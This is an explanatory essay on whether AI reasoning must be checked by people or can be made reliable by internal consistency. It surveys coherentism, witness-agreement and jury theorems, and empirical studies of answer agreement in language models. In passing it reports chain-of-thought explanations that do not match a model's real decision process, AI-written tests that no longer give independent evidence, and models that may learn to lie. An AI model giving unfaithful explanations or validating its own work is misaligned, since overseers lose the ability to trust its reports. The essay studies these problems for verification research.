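# Must humans verify AI reasoning, or can internal consistency make it reliable?

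## What does it mean to check AI reasoning, and what do the two sides claim?

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding agents, write arguments as well as answers, and many of those arguments are too difficult for their readers to follow. Philosophers, mathematicians and computer scientists disagree about what could make such reasoning reliable. Some hold that people must be able to check it. Others hold that agreement and logical consistency among a system's own outputs can make it partly, perhaps entirely, reliable.

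Suppose a user who knows no organic chemistry asks a model a graduate-level question on the subject, with four possible answers. The model answers C and gives a page of orderly argument. The user runs the question fifty times and gets C every time. A fifty-first run would very likely give C too, but the user has no basis for inferring from this that C is correct. The page of argument does not provide one, because the user cannot tell a sound step from one that is merely plausible.

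Someone with an answer key can measure how closely agreement tracks correctness. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed data from 53 participants in a graduate computing course, who drew fifty answers per question from models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard four-option science questions, the largest model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the results. Its majority answer was right in 52% of these high-agreement results, only about four percentage points more than the 48% across all results. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025 and its successors make far fewer mistakes, but the user in the example has no answer key and cannot tell how much more likely an answer is to be right when the model gives it consistently.

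The answer key is an example of *ground truth*, which means the correct answers, established independently of the system being tested. *Reliability* is how often a system's conclusions are true on a stated range of questions. The range must be stated because a model can be reliable on school algebra but not on chemistry. *Verification* means testing a conclusion, or the reasoning behind it, against something other than the reasoner's own assertion, such as an experiment, a proof-checking program or a competent reader.

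### How a model produces an answer

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, they run the model over a very large body of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This procedure does not label sentences as true or false. Developers usually train the resulting *pretrained model* further to act as an assistant, often with ratings from people, who may reward helpfulness, brevity or truthfulness.

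Software generates an answer by drawing one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appending it to the text, and repeating. Because the draw is random, two runs of the same question can differ, which is why repeating a question is informative. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) describes the usual argument that an uncertain model will give varied answers, so agreement between runs is evidence of correctness.

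A *chain of thought* is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. The model produces both token by token, and the answer depends on the reasoning already written. The chain of thought often improves the answer, but it is not a transcript of the computation inside the network. *Position* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper arguing for human validation of AI, cites experiments in which the written explanation did not match the process behind the model's decision. A tidy argument and fifty matching answers are also not two separate signs of truth. Althoubi compared the same models with and without a chain of thought. With it, the models made fewer errors, but the wrong answers matched more often in all ten comparisons.

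### Four kinds of internal consistency

The word "consistency" covers at least four properties, and a system can have one without the others.

- Freedom from logical contradiction: the model does not assert both that Paris is in France and that it is not.
- Probabilities that obey the probability rules: a model that puts the chance of rain at 90% does not put the chance of no rain at 60%.
- Agreement among repeated answers: the model picks the same option in 47 runs out of 50. The technical literature calls this self-consistency; *sample agreement* is a plainer name. When different models give the same answer, that is *cross-model agreement*.
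- Mutual support among claims, or *coherence*: "it rained an hour ago", "the streets are wet" and "people are carrying umbrellas" each make the others more likely.

Coherence requires statements to support each other, not just to avoid contradiction. "Paris is in France" and "copper conducts electricity" are consistent, but neither supports the other. The chemistry user has observed only that the sampled answers all agree. The same model might still contradict them if the question were reworded.

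### The case for human checking

When a system checks its own answer, the check draws on the same training as the answer. If the model learned a mistake from its training data, every sample may repeat it, and so may a second model trained on similar text. These are *correlated errors*, which answers or models share more often than they would if their errors were independent. Drawing more samples does not remove them. Liu and colleagues conclude that self-checking methods measure a model's internal states but do not establish whether those states correspond to the truth. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect correlated errors to give false confidence to people who use AI to verify AI.

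On this view, correction therefore has to come from outside the system, and ultimately from people, because people write the answer keys, run the experiments and decide what a test was supposed to measure. If nobody can check the reasoning, readers have only the AI's word for it. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) says, "Users cannot trust what they cannot verify." It gives the example of software tests, which developers often rely on to show that code works. When an AI writes both the code and the tests, the tests are no longer independent evidence.

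Readable output does not meet the demand either. Liu and colleagues distinguish being able to read and interpret a claim from being able to establish whether it holds. With a dictionary, the chemistry user may understand what a claim says and still be unable to tell whether it is true.

### The case for coherence

Defenders of internal checks can start by pointing to the weakness of human checks. In the model of Catalini and colleagues, the cost of automating a task keeps falling with computing power, while human time and experience limit how far the cost of verification can fall. The gap between the two costs widens, and automation also removes the junior jobs in which future checkers would have learned to check. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly argues that a software team can't review more code just because its AI agents write more. It adds that a change that is easy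 to approve can look much like one that somebody has verified. Some claims are also inherently slower to check than to make. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei gives the example of a new diet, which takes a moment to propose and years to test.

The reinforcement-learning researcher Rich Sutton (2001) argued that an AI must ensure its own knowledge is correct if its designers are not to carry that burden. *Self Verification, The Key to AI* claims that an AI can gain and maintain knowledge only to the extent that it can check that knowledge itself. Sutton meant checking against experience. To verify that there is a book on the table, for example, a machine would need the sights and sensations involved in picking it up. His argument therefore does not support the view that internal consistency alone can make AI reasoning reliable.

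The argument for coherence starts from a model's training text, much of which is true. True statements fit together because they describe a single world, while errors come from many sources and tend to conflict with the truths and with one another. A false claim about the product of a reaction, for example, should conflict with the text's information about bond energies, similar reactions and laboratory yields. A system that searches for the best-supported set of claims should then end up mostly with truths, across more subjects than any human reader could cover. Researchers have even trained models on the models' own coherence instead of human labels.

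There is some evidence that language models have the kind of consistency this argument relies on. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable pretrained models revise their probabilities more closely in line with probability theory. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven leading models on a basic probability rule and found that persistent violations were a signal of error. Incoherence can therefore help identify mistakes, but coherence is weaker evidence that a model is right, because a model can be wrong without contradicting itself. The argument also assumes that truth outweighs organised error in the training text and that the supporting claims are not copies of one another. Coherence cannot establish either assumption. The formal theory of agreement gives a precise version of the second.

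### Do norms of coherence apply to language models at all?

All this assumes that a contradiction in a model's output is a fault. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) asks whether it is one. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, whereas a toaster is arational because the rules of rationality don't apply to it.

Their answer depends on what makes a belief defective. Being false is enough to make a belief defective, but not a daydream. The standard for a purely pretrained model's internal states is how well they help predict text. Because the text contradicts itself, a model can meet that standard by reproducing the contradictions, and no norm of coherence applies to it. Training for truthfulness changes the standard, because developers then select internal states for their contribution to true answers. Falsity becomes a defect, and so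 does incoherence, since contradictory claims cannot all be true.

Degrees of belief, or *credences*, need a further step, because a model assigns probabilities to tokens and not to propositions. Hofweber and colleagues propose asking the model "Is it the case that p?" and adding up the probabilities of every way of assenting, as(p), and of every way of dissenting, ds(p). The credence is then

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

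The division excludes evasive replies. The formula doesn't force the credences in p and not-p to sum to 1, so a model can fail the test.

In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce used accuracy to argue that credences in a proposition and its negation should sum to 1. We can score a set of credences by adding their squared distances from the truth, counting a true proposition as 1 and a false one as 0, so a lower score is better. Credences of 0.9 in rain and 0.6 in no rain score 0.37 if it rains and 0.97 if it does not. Credences of 0.65 and 0.35, which sum to 1, do better in both cases, scoring 0.245 and 0.845. Joyce proved that every incoherent set of credences has a coherent rival that is more accurate whatever happens, so anything that aims at truth has a reason to be coherent.

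The theorem supports the coherence side less than it may seem to, because it compares an incoherent set of credences with one particular rival and does not rank every coherent set above every incoherent one. Credences of 0.05 in rain and 0.95 in no rain are coherent, but if it rains they score 1.805, far worse than the incoherent pair.

Hofweber and colleagues also concede that human raters reward what they *believe* to be true, which may not track the truth closely enough. Their measure fails for a model that has learned to lie. When a model tuned for truth contradicts itself, the cause may be a failure of rationality, or the model may be accurately reproducing inconsistencies in its training text. Researchers cannot distinguish the two in current models.

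Later work mostly avoids the normative question. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models are rarely exactly coherent and treats coherence as a matter of degree. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) recommends testing a model within one assigned role, such as weather forecaster, because it is unclear whether probabilities given in different roles should match. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) asks whether attributing beliefs to a model helps predict its actions, and finds that the probabilities a model states measure its beliefs fairly well, especially in highly capable models. So it is reasonable to count incoherence as a fault in assistants that developers have tuned for truthfulness, but research has yet to show how likely coherent beliefs are to be true.

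### Machine-checked proof and track record

Two intermediate positions accept that a system needs checking from outside but deny that a person must read the reasoning.

One approach relies on machine-checked proof. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released an AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of code for Lean, a *proof assistant*, which is software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof within about a day. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, two independent tools confirmed that the theorem proved was exactly that statement, and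 several separately written checkers accepted the proof. This is full verification, and nobody had to read the 17 million lines. The method works only for claims that someone can state in a formal language, which excludes most of chemistry, medicine and law.

The other position relies on a track record, meaning a history of conclusions that somebody has compared with ground truth. In the document describing the character it intends for its Claude models, Anthropic observes that people rely on a good doctor or an encyclopedia without being able to check either. It says this is appropriate only if the source is reliable and people's trust responds to whether it is. It also holds that humans cannot yet verify whether an AI's values and abilities are good enough for its judgment to be trusted with a given set of actions. Relying on a track record reduces human checking but does not eliminate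 it. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) describes a related way to save effort, using fast, weak checks throughout the reasoning and strong, resource-intensive ones on a small, chosen fraction of it.

### Three meanings of "must"

Whether people must verify AI reasoning depends on what the checking is for, and people who argue about it often confuse the different purposes. About three hours before the Lean certification appeared, the Association for Human Mathematics published its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). It objected that no human could reasonably claim to be responsible for the proof, or even to understand it, and that no mathematician could confirm its correctness with full certainty, but these objections call for different remedies.

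Human checking is *needed for truth* if a system's conclusions would be true less often without it. This is a question about reliability, and experiments can answer it one field at a time. The Riemann proof needed no human reading because the checkers verified it, but no such checker exists for the chemistry question.

Checking is *needed for justified belief* if a person has no good reason to accept a conclusion without it. The chemistry user may well hold a true belief and still lack a good reason for it. The two sides can agree on every fact about reliability and still disagree about what counts as a good reason. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, value proof because a person can in principle check it without trusting anyone. A certificate from Lean does not meet that standard for a reader who cannot follow the proof, though it easily meets the standard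 people apply to encyclopedias. Duede and Davey, in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, use a different standard. They hold that the computer proof of the four colour theorem gave mathematicians genuine mathematical knowledge because the program automated human forms of reasoning, but that the opacity of language models is an obstacle to gaining such knowledge from them in the same way.

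Checking is *needed for responsibility* if somebody has to answer for the result. Liu and colleagues argue that high-stakes work would still need this checking even if an AI could verify its own outputs perfectly, because a person who understands the content must accept responsibility for its use. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* likewise recommends leaving the verdict with a named person. Naming someone is not enough if that person sees too little of the work, is brought in too late or has no authority to stop it.

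## When does agreement make a claim more likely to be true?

The idea that a system's internal consistency could replace outside checking is much older than AI. Philosophers call it *coherentism*, the view that beliefs are justified by how they fit together. Since the 1990s they have debated it using probability theory, which gives exact conditions under which agreement counts as evidence.

### The regress problem

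Coherentism answers a puzzle about reasons. Lucy believes she will pass tomorrow's exam because she has prepared well. That reason is also a belief, so it needs a reason too, and so does the next one. *Foundationalists* hold that the chain ends in beliefs that need no support from other beliefs, such as simple reports of what a person sees. Without such an end, the chain either goes on forever or circles back on itself. Someone who defends C with B, B with A, and A with C has given no reason for any of them.

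In 1985 the philosopher Laurence BonJour argued that justification belongs primarily to a whole system of beliefs, and that a system is justified if it is coherent enough. A single belief is justified because it is part of such a system. On this view, support does not run in a chain from one belief to the next, so the regress never starts.

Erik Olsson, one of coherentism's main critics, sets out BonJour's criteria for coherence in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*. A coherent system contains no contradictions. Its beliefs support one another through many strong inferences, and it has few unexplained anomalies and few parts unconnected to the rest. BonJour gave no rule for weighing these criteria when they conflict.

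Critics of coherentism raise two old objections. According to the *isolation objection*, coherence is a relation among beliefs, so a system of beliefs could be perfectly coherent and have no connection with the world. A well-plotted novel is coherent, but nobody takes that as evidence that its events happened. The *alternative-systems objection* adds that for any coherent system there could be another, equally coherent, that contradicts it. For example, a detective story might have two endings that both fit every clue. If coherence were enough for justification, a reader would be equally justified in believing either ending.

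Most coherentists respond by giving a special role to beliefs that are close to experience. BonJour chose "cognitively spontaneous" beliefs, which occur to a person without inference, as when someone looks up and believes that a friend is in the room. These beliefs connect the person's other beliefs to the world. But if they must have some credibility of their own before coherence can add to it, then the theory has a foundation after all, though a weak one.

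### Lewis's unreliable witnesses

C. I. Lewis had already taken the weak-foundation view in 1946. He asked readers to imagine "relatively unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story". Although one such report is poor evidence, several together can make the story almost certain, because false witnesses could have told any of a huge number of stories and would be very unlikely to choose the same one. Lewis compared such chance agreement to drawing the only white marble from a very large lot several times in a row. But he insisted that agreement helps only if each report has some initial credibility.

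BonJour used the same example to argue the opposite. He wrote that if the witnesses are truly independent, enough agreement will leave truth-telling as the only available explanation, even if no report had any credibility to begin with.

Probability theory can settle this dispute once its terms are precise. Let A be the claim, and let E1 and E2 be the events that witness 1 and witness 2 report it. P(A | E1) means the probability of A given that witness 1 has reported it. BonJour's position then combines three conditions:

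- *Conditional independence*: once we fix whether A is true, one witness's report does not change the probability of the other's. So P(E2 | E1, A) = P(E2 | A), and P(E2 | E1, not-A) = P(E2 | not-A).
- *Nonfoundationalism*: one report alone leaves the probability of the claim where it was. So P(A | E1) = P(A), and likewise for E2.
- *Coherence justification*: the two reports together raise it. So P(A | E1, E2) > P(A).

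Michael Huemer showed in 1997 that these conditions are inconsistent, and Olsson gave a more general proof in 2002. If conditional independence and nonfoundationalism both hold, coherence justification is false. The reason is easiest to see in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. By Bayes's theorem, and given conditional independence,

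odds after both reports = odds before × P(E1 | A)/P(E1 | not-A) × P(E2 | A)/P(E2 | not-A).

Each fraction is how often a witness makes the report when it is true, divided by how often the witness makes it when it is false. Nonfoundationalism requires both fractions to equal 1, since otherwise a single report would change the odds. Multiplying the odds by 1 for each report leaves them unchanged, however many witnesses agree.

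Suppose a claim starts with a probability of 0.1, so its odds are 1 to 9. Each witness reports it with probability 0.5 if it is true and 0.05 if it is false, so each independent report multiplies the odds by 10. One report raises the odds to 10 to 9, a probability of about 0.53. A second raises them to 100 to 9, or 0.92, and a third to 1,000 to 9, or 0.99. In this case, Lewis is right that weak witnesses can produce near-certainty. The table compares these witnesses with three other kinds.

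| Witnesses who agree | All independent | Each later witness copies the first with probability ½ | Later witnesses always copy the first | Reports equally likely whether the claim is true or false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.10 |

### Why agreement among worthless witnesses seems impressive

Many people find the last column hard to believe. Roche's *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification* describes a crime with ten equally likely suspects. Twenty witnesses, who have not conferred, all name Smith. If no witness has any individual credibility, the probability that Smith is guilty is still 0.1. Their agreement seems to show that they are telling the truth, because if they were lying, they could have named any of nine other people.

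Olsson and Tomoji Shogenji found that a witness with no credibility is probably a liar, which this intuition leaves out. Suppose there are ten suspects, and every witness is either a truth-teller, who always names the culprit, or a liar, who always names a randomly chosen innocent suspect. A report then carries no information only if liars are nine times as common as truth-tellers. The chance that three witnesses all tell the truth is 0.1³, or 0.001. The chance that all three lie is 0.9³, or 0.729, and three liars choose the same innocent person 1 time in 81, so the chance of a unanimous lie is 0.009. A unanimous lie is therefore nine times as likely as a unanimous truth, and the accused is guilty with probability 0.1. Each additional witness divides both chances by ten, so their ratio stays the same.

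The result is very different if a witness is as likely to be a truth-teller as a liar. One report then raises the probability of Smith's guilt from 0.1 to 0.5, and a second raises it to 0.9. People who imagine a witness they know nothing about are probably imagining this case, in which a single report is already good evidence.

In *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement*, Roche defends coherentism by arguing that a fair test of coherence should assume ignorance about whether the sources are reliable, rather than assume that they are probably unreliable. He also argues that coherentists never needed the probabilistic form of nonfoundationalism. They deny that a belief can be *justified* without support from other beliefs, but they can accept that a person's believing something makes it more probable. This may well save coherentism as a theory of justification, but it helps less in deciding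 whether to trust an unfamiliar source, because agreement does not establish the assumed even chance that the source is a truth-teller. Roche himself notes that if every liar had a strong motive to name Smith, their agreement would be no surprise.

BonJour also claimed that agreement would eventually point to the truth even if the witnesses were known to be habitual liars. He was partly right, since a report can be evidence even when it is more likely false than true. If the claim in the table started at 0.01, one report would raise it only to 0.09, so the report would probably be false. Three independent reports would raise it to 0.91. But if witnesses were less likely to make a report when it was true than when it was false, each matching report would lower the probability.

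Witnesses who repeat one sentence are a crude model of coherence, and James Van Cleve's example is closer to ordinary reasoning. Someone remembers a commotion in the night, a smell of skunk and a closed garbage can, and in the morning finds the can knocked over. These are different facts that make each other more likely. Olsson argues that here too, each memory must have some credibility for their fit to make them more likely to be true.

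### Copies of one source

The columns for copying show what happens when the reports aren't independent. If witness 2 repeats whatever witness 1 says, the second report is certain whether the claim is true or false, so its fraction is 1 and the probability stays at 0.53. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein illustrated the mistake of treating a copy as further evidence. He imagined someone buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it said was true. The copies would agree even if the story were wrong.

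Partial copying also removes much of the value of agreement as evidence. In the table's second column, each later witness copies the first witness half the time and otherwise reports independently. Three such witnesses give 0.69, less than two independent witnesses would give.

Dependence can also arise inside a single mind. In a review of Olsson's *Against Coherence*, Huemer (2006) notes that someone who seems to remember one event becomes more likely to "remember" others that fit it. A language model's chain of thought has the same problem. If an early step is wrong, later steps may fit it because they followed from it, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

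### Can agreement create credibility after all?

Huemer later decided that conditional independence, which he had assumed in his own refutation of coherentism, was too strong a requirement. It was meant to exclude copying, and weaker conditions can do that. *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* replaces it with the requirement that, once witness 1 has asserted A, witness 2 is more likely to agree if A is true than if it is false: P(E2 | E1, A) > P(E2 | E1, not-A).

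An example shows how two reports that are useless individually could then be useful together. Suppose each witness asserts A half the time, whether or not it is true. If A is true, both assert it with probability 0.4 and neither does with probability 0.4. If A is false, each of these probabilities is 0.1. In the remaining cases, only one witness asserts A. One report alone is no evidence about A, but joint assertion is four times as likely when A is true, which raises a prior of 0.1 to 0.31. Joint silence is also four times as likely when A is true, so it would support A just as strongly. Huemer proved that his weaker condition always has this kind of unwelcome consequence when combined with the original nonfoundationalism.

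He therefore revised nonfoundationalism as well. A report now has no credibility on its own if it leaves the probability of A unchanged when the other witness does not concur (P(A | E1, not-E2) = P(A)). The revised conditions are consistent, and silence no longer counts in favour of A. But they imply that the first report already has some credibility in Lewis's sense. Before anyone has heard from witness 2, the probability of A given the first report is an average of two cases. It is above the prior if witness 2 will concur and equal to the prior if not, so the average is above the prior. Huemer still finds coherentism implausible and claims only that probability theory does not refute it.

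In *Coherence & Confirmation*, Poston (2021) defends BonJour with a story about his own house. One night he saw an odd shadow on the floor of his young son's room. Later the toddler said something like "snake", and a few days after that his six-year-old daughter said "Oh, it's a snake" while playing. His children often played make-believe, and Poston thought nothing of the first two events until the third made him see how they all fit together. He searched the room and found a snake.

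Poston accepts the theorem but says that nonfoundationalism describes a person's beliefs at one moment. Noticing that the reports fit together can change how much evidence each one provides. In Olsson's model of the witnesses, giving the reports no credibility means being certain that the sources are unreliable, and the standard rule for updating probabilities never revises a certainty, although people do. Someone who takes for granted that a coin is fair will stop assuming it after 723 heads in 1,000 flips. Poston proposes a different updating rule that lets a person return to more basic standards of evidence when this happens.

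Poston reports that some listeners offered a simpler explanation, that an ideal reasoner would have treated the shadow and the toddler's remark as very slight evidence from the start. This explanation, which is also Lewis's view, fits the story at least as well. In either case, the reports had some value as evidence because a real snake had caused them. *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* (Duddy, 2013) shows a narrower exception to the impossibility result, which does not apply when the testimonies also agree on incidental details.

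In other work, Poston rejects the probabilistic framework and appeals instead to the philosopher Paul Thagard's theory of *explanatory coherence*. In this theory, two claims cohere if one explains the other, or if together they explain something else. A reasoner should accept the set of claims that preserves the most connections of this kind while separating claims that conflict. The proofs about witnesses do not directly apply to such a system. However, one of Thagard's principles gives observation reports some acceptability of their own, so his theory also has a weak foundation.

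### Is a more coherent story more likely to be true?

Lewis assumes that the sources are independent and that each has some credibility. Two theorems show that, even under these assumptions, no numerical measure of coherence can guarantee that the more coherent of two sets of reports is more likely to be true, other things being equal.

A coherence measure uses the probabilities of the reported claims to score how well they agree. The overlap measure divides the probability that all the claims are true by the probability that at least one is. With ten equally likely suspects, two witnesses who both name John score 1. If one says "John or James" and the other "John or Mary", they score 1/3. Shogenji's measure divides the probability that all the claims are true by the product of their separate probabilities, which gives 10 for the first pair and 2.5 for the second. The measures differ when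 both witnesses say "John, Paul or Mary". The overlap measure still gives 1, but Shogenji's falls from 10 to about 3.3, because agreement on a vague claim is less striking.

Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved the earlier theorem in 2003. Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, give a version with numbers. Take two sets of three claims, S and T. Before any reports arrive, each has a 5% chance of being entirely true. The other possibilities differ:

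| | One claim false | Two claims false | All three false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set S | 30% | 10% | 55% |
| Set T | 20% | 70% | 5% |

Independent witnesses now report all three claims in each set. Bovens and Hartmann define a witness's reliability as 1 minus the ratio of the probability of reporting a false claim to the probability of reporting a true one, so the witnesses who reported true claims with probability 0.5 and false ones with probability 0.05 have a reliability of 0.9. At that reliability, T is more likely than S to be entirely true (0.65 against 0.61). If reliability falls to 0.5, S is more likely (0.17 against 0.15). Good witnesses rarely make two mistakes at once, so if they are wrong, it is usually about exactly one claim, and that is more likely in S. Poor witnesses make two mistakes fairly often, which lowers T's probability more than S's. So whichever set a measure ranks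 as more coherent, that set is less likely to be entirely true at some level of reliability.

Olsson (2005), in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, reaches a similar conclusion with just two witnesses who make the same claim. Each is either perfectly reliable, with probability r, or a guesser who makes the claim as often as its prior probability h. After both have made it, its probability is

(h + r(1 − h))² / (h + r²(1 − h)).

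The table applies this formula with r = 0.2. The last column gives the updated probability that a particular witness is reliable.

| Prior probability of the claim | Shogenji's coherence score | Probability after both witnesses agree | Probability that a witness is reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

As the coherence score rises from 2 to 10, the probability of the claim falls and then rises. An improbable claim starts with a lower prior, but witnesses who are guessing rarely agree on it, so agreement is better evidence that the witnesses know something. Which effect is larger depends on r. Olsson shows that for any coherence measure that depends on the prior, the more coherent case is less probable for some value of r.

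### How much the impossibility theorems matter

Critics of the theorems mostly dispute what it means to keep other things equal. Olsson lets the prior probability of the claim vary, and Huemer objects that a fair comparison would hold the prior of every individual claim fixed. Holding those priors fixed blocks the proofs. Olsson answers in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that if we hold enough things fixed, more coherence will mean more truth by definition, and the link between them will no longer be interesting. Bovens and Hartmann would instead give up the assumption that we can always say which of two sets is more coherent.

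Huemer also rejects the assumption that coherence depends only on what the reports say. Agreement is impressive when two witnesses independently assert A, but not when one witness asserts A twice, even though the content is the same. This seems right, and it means that someone who reads fifty matching answers cannot tell from their text whether they come from fifty sources or one.

The theorems also allow coherence to be useful most of the time. In Staffan Angere's computer simulations, higher coherence usually went with higher probability for almost all the measures of coherence that philosophers take seriously. Coherence would then be a rule of thumb, and how often it fails in practice depends on how closely real sources resemble the simulated ones.

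A different proposal treats coherence as a sign that the sources are reliable. In the table above, the probability that a witness is reliable rises with every increase in coherence. It barely moves from 0.20 when the witnesses agree on an even-odds claim, but reaches 0.84 when they agree on a one-in-a-hundred claim. Olsson and Stefan Schubert showed that, for some measures of coherence, greater coherence makes reliability more probable in a standard case, although Schubert later proved that this holds for no measure in general. The inference also requires that unreliable sources make different mistakes. If the guessers had all learned the same mistake, they would often agree on it and look reliable when they were not.

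### Counting votes that are not independent

Practical systems often combine several answers by majority vote. The mathematical case for this goes back to the first jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If a group votes on a question with two possible answers, and each voter is right with the same probability above one half, independently of the others, then the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the (odd-numbered) group and approaches 1. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right about 65% of the time, a majority of nine 73%, and a majority of 101 about 98%. When each voter is right less than half the time, larger groups do worse. If each voter is right 40% of the time, a majority of nine is right only 27% of the time.

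Secret ballots do not make votes independent in the required sense. Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann explain in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* that voters who never influence each other can still be affected by the same causes, such as the same evidence, concepts, methods or noisy room. If a witness's convincing lie misleads one voter, it probably misleads the others too.

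One remedy is to consider votes with the shared causes held fixed, since they may be independent once we know, for example, that the evidence was misleading. But then there are some situations in which voters are right less than half the time. Suppose each voter is right 80% of the time on the 70% of questions where the shared evidence is good, and 30% of the time on the rest, where it misleads. An individual is right 65% of the time overall. A huge group gets almost every question with good evidence right and almost every question with misleading evidence wrong, so its accuracy approaches 70% rather than 100%. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's version of the theorem, larger groups do better, but the quality of the evidence limits the accuracy of even an infinitely large group.

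Repeated answers from one language model are an extreme case. The samples are independent given the model and the question, but taking more of them only makes us more certain which answer the model is most likely to give.

Different models are neither copies nor fully independent, and a formula that the statistician Leslie Kish published in 1965 puts a number on where they stand. Score every vote 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. If the votes are independent, the variance of the average of n scores, a measure of how much chance affects it, is 1/n of the variance of one score. If every pair of voters has the same correlation r between their errors, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r. The group's average is then only as steady as that of a smaller independent group, whose size is the *effective number of votes*:

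n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

When the correlation r is 0, every vote counts in full, and when r is 1, the whole group counts as one voter. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found an average correlation of 0.44 when nine language models judged which of two answers was better. Dividing nine votes by 4.52 (1 + 8 × 0.44) gives 1.99, so the nine models counted as about two. Adding more models with the same correlation would hardly help, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, or about 2.3.

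The formula assumes that all pairs of voters are about equally correlated. It also requires a value for r. Finding that value requires comparing the models' answers with ground truth, because two models that often agree may both be usually right or may make the same mistakes.

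## How often is an AI right when its answers agree?

To measure how well agreement predicts a correct answer, researchers need questions whose answers they already know. They have used such questions to test single models answering many times and groups of different models answering once each.

### Majority votes, semantic entropy and agreement between layers

In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), Xuezhi Wang and colleagues proposed running a model many times on the same question and taking the most common final answer, even if the reasoning differs between runs. Suppose a model gets a sum right in 40% of its runs, and no wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time. Any one run is probably wrong, but the most common answer in fifty runs will almost always be right. Voting considerably improved accuracy on tests of reasoning. Developers later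 began to use the share of runs that agree as a measure of confidence, for example to decide which questions to pass on to a more expensive model.

Voting works only if software can tell when two answers are the same, which is easy for numbers but harder for sentences, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy* (2024), Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues used a language model to put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, then measured how widely the answers spread over the groups. In the simplest version, if a fraction pᵢ of the answers falls in group i, the *semantic entropy* is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. Ten answers that all mean Paris score 0, eight that mean Paris and two that mean Lyon score 0.72, and ten different cities score 3.32. A high score means the answers may be made up.

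Neither method can catch a mistake that a model makes every time. If the model in the arithmetic example gave the same wrong number in the other 60% of its runs, voting would lower its accuracy on that sum from 40% to under 10%. Ten identical answers have a semantic entropy of 0 whether they are right or wrong. Farquhar and colleagues claimed only to detect arbitrary errors, which change from run to run. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Tan and colleagues on errors that stay the same. Tan and colleagues found that larger models do not make these errors less often and that four families of detection methods all have difficulty detecting them.

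Agreement can also be measured within a single run. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and its next token is normally read from the last one. In *Calibrating Reasoning in Language Models with Internal Consistency* (2024), Xie, Guo and colleagues also read an answer from every earlier layer and counted how many matched the final answer. On true-or-false questions, the Llama 2 and Mistral models they tested had more matching layers when they were right. When several runs voted on an answer, giving more weight to runs with more matching layers improved accuracy by 1.8% to 4.9%, depending on the model. The readings from the earlier layers had to be corrected first, because on one logic test the second-to-last layer of a Llama 2 model gave "True" a probability above 90% whatever the question. The layers are also trained together, so they can share a learned mistake.

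### Fifty answers from one model

The most detailed test of repeated answers is Ding's audit of July 2026, for which the 53 course participants collected 265,000 answers. Besides GPQA Diamond, they used problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Ding ranked the questions by how strongly the fifty answers to each one agreed, then calculated how closely that ranking matched whether the majority answer was right. The rank correlation, where 0 means no relationship, was positive for every model, test and style of prompt, but only between 0.20 and 0.59.

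The table shows the results on GPQA. Comparing the two error rates, in the third and fourth columns, shows what high agreement adds.

| Model | Results with at least 80% agreement | Majority wrong in those results | Majority wrong in all results | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 50% | 60% | 0.21 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62% | 36% | 48% | 0.35 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with chain of thought | 59% | 28% | 42% | 0.38 |
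| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% | 52% | 0.20 |

GPT-4.1's answers agreed with each other the most, but it was no more accurate than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini on the same questions. Its answers agreed on nearly every question, so agreement was little help in telling right answers from wrong ones. Ding notes that training on human ratings can concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right, but did not test whether this was the cause.

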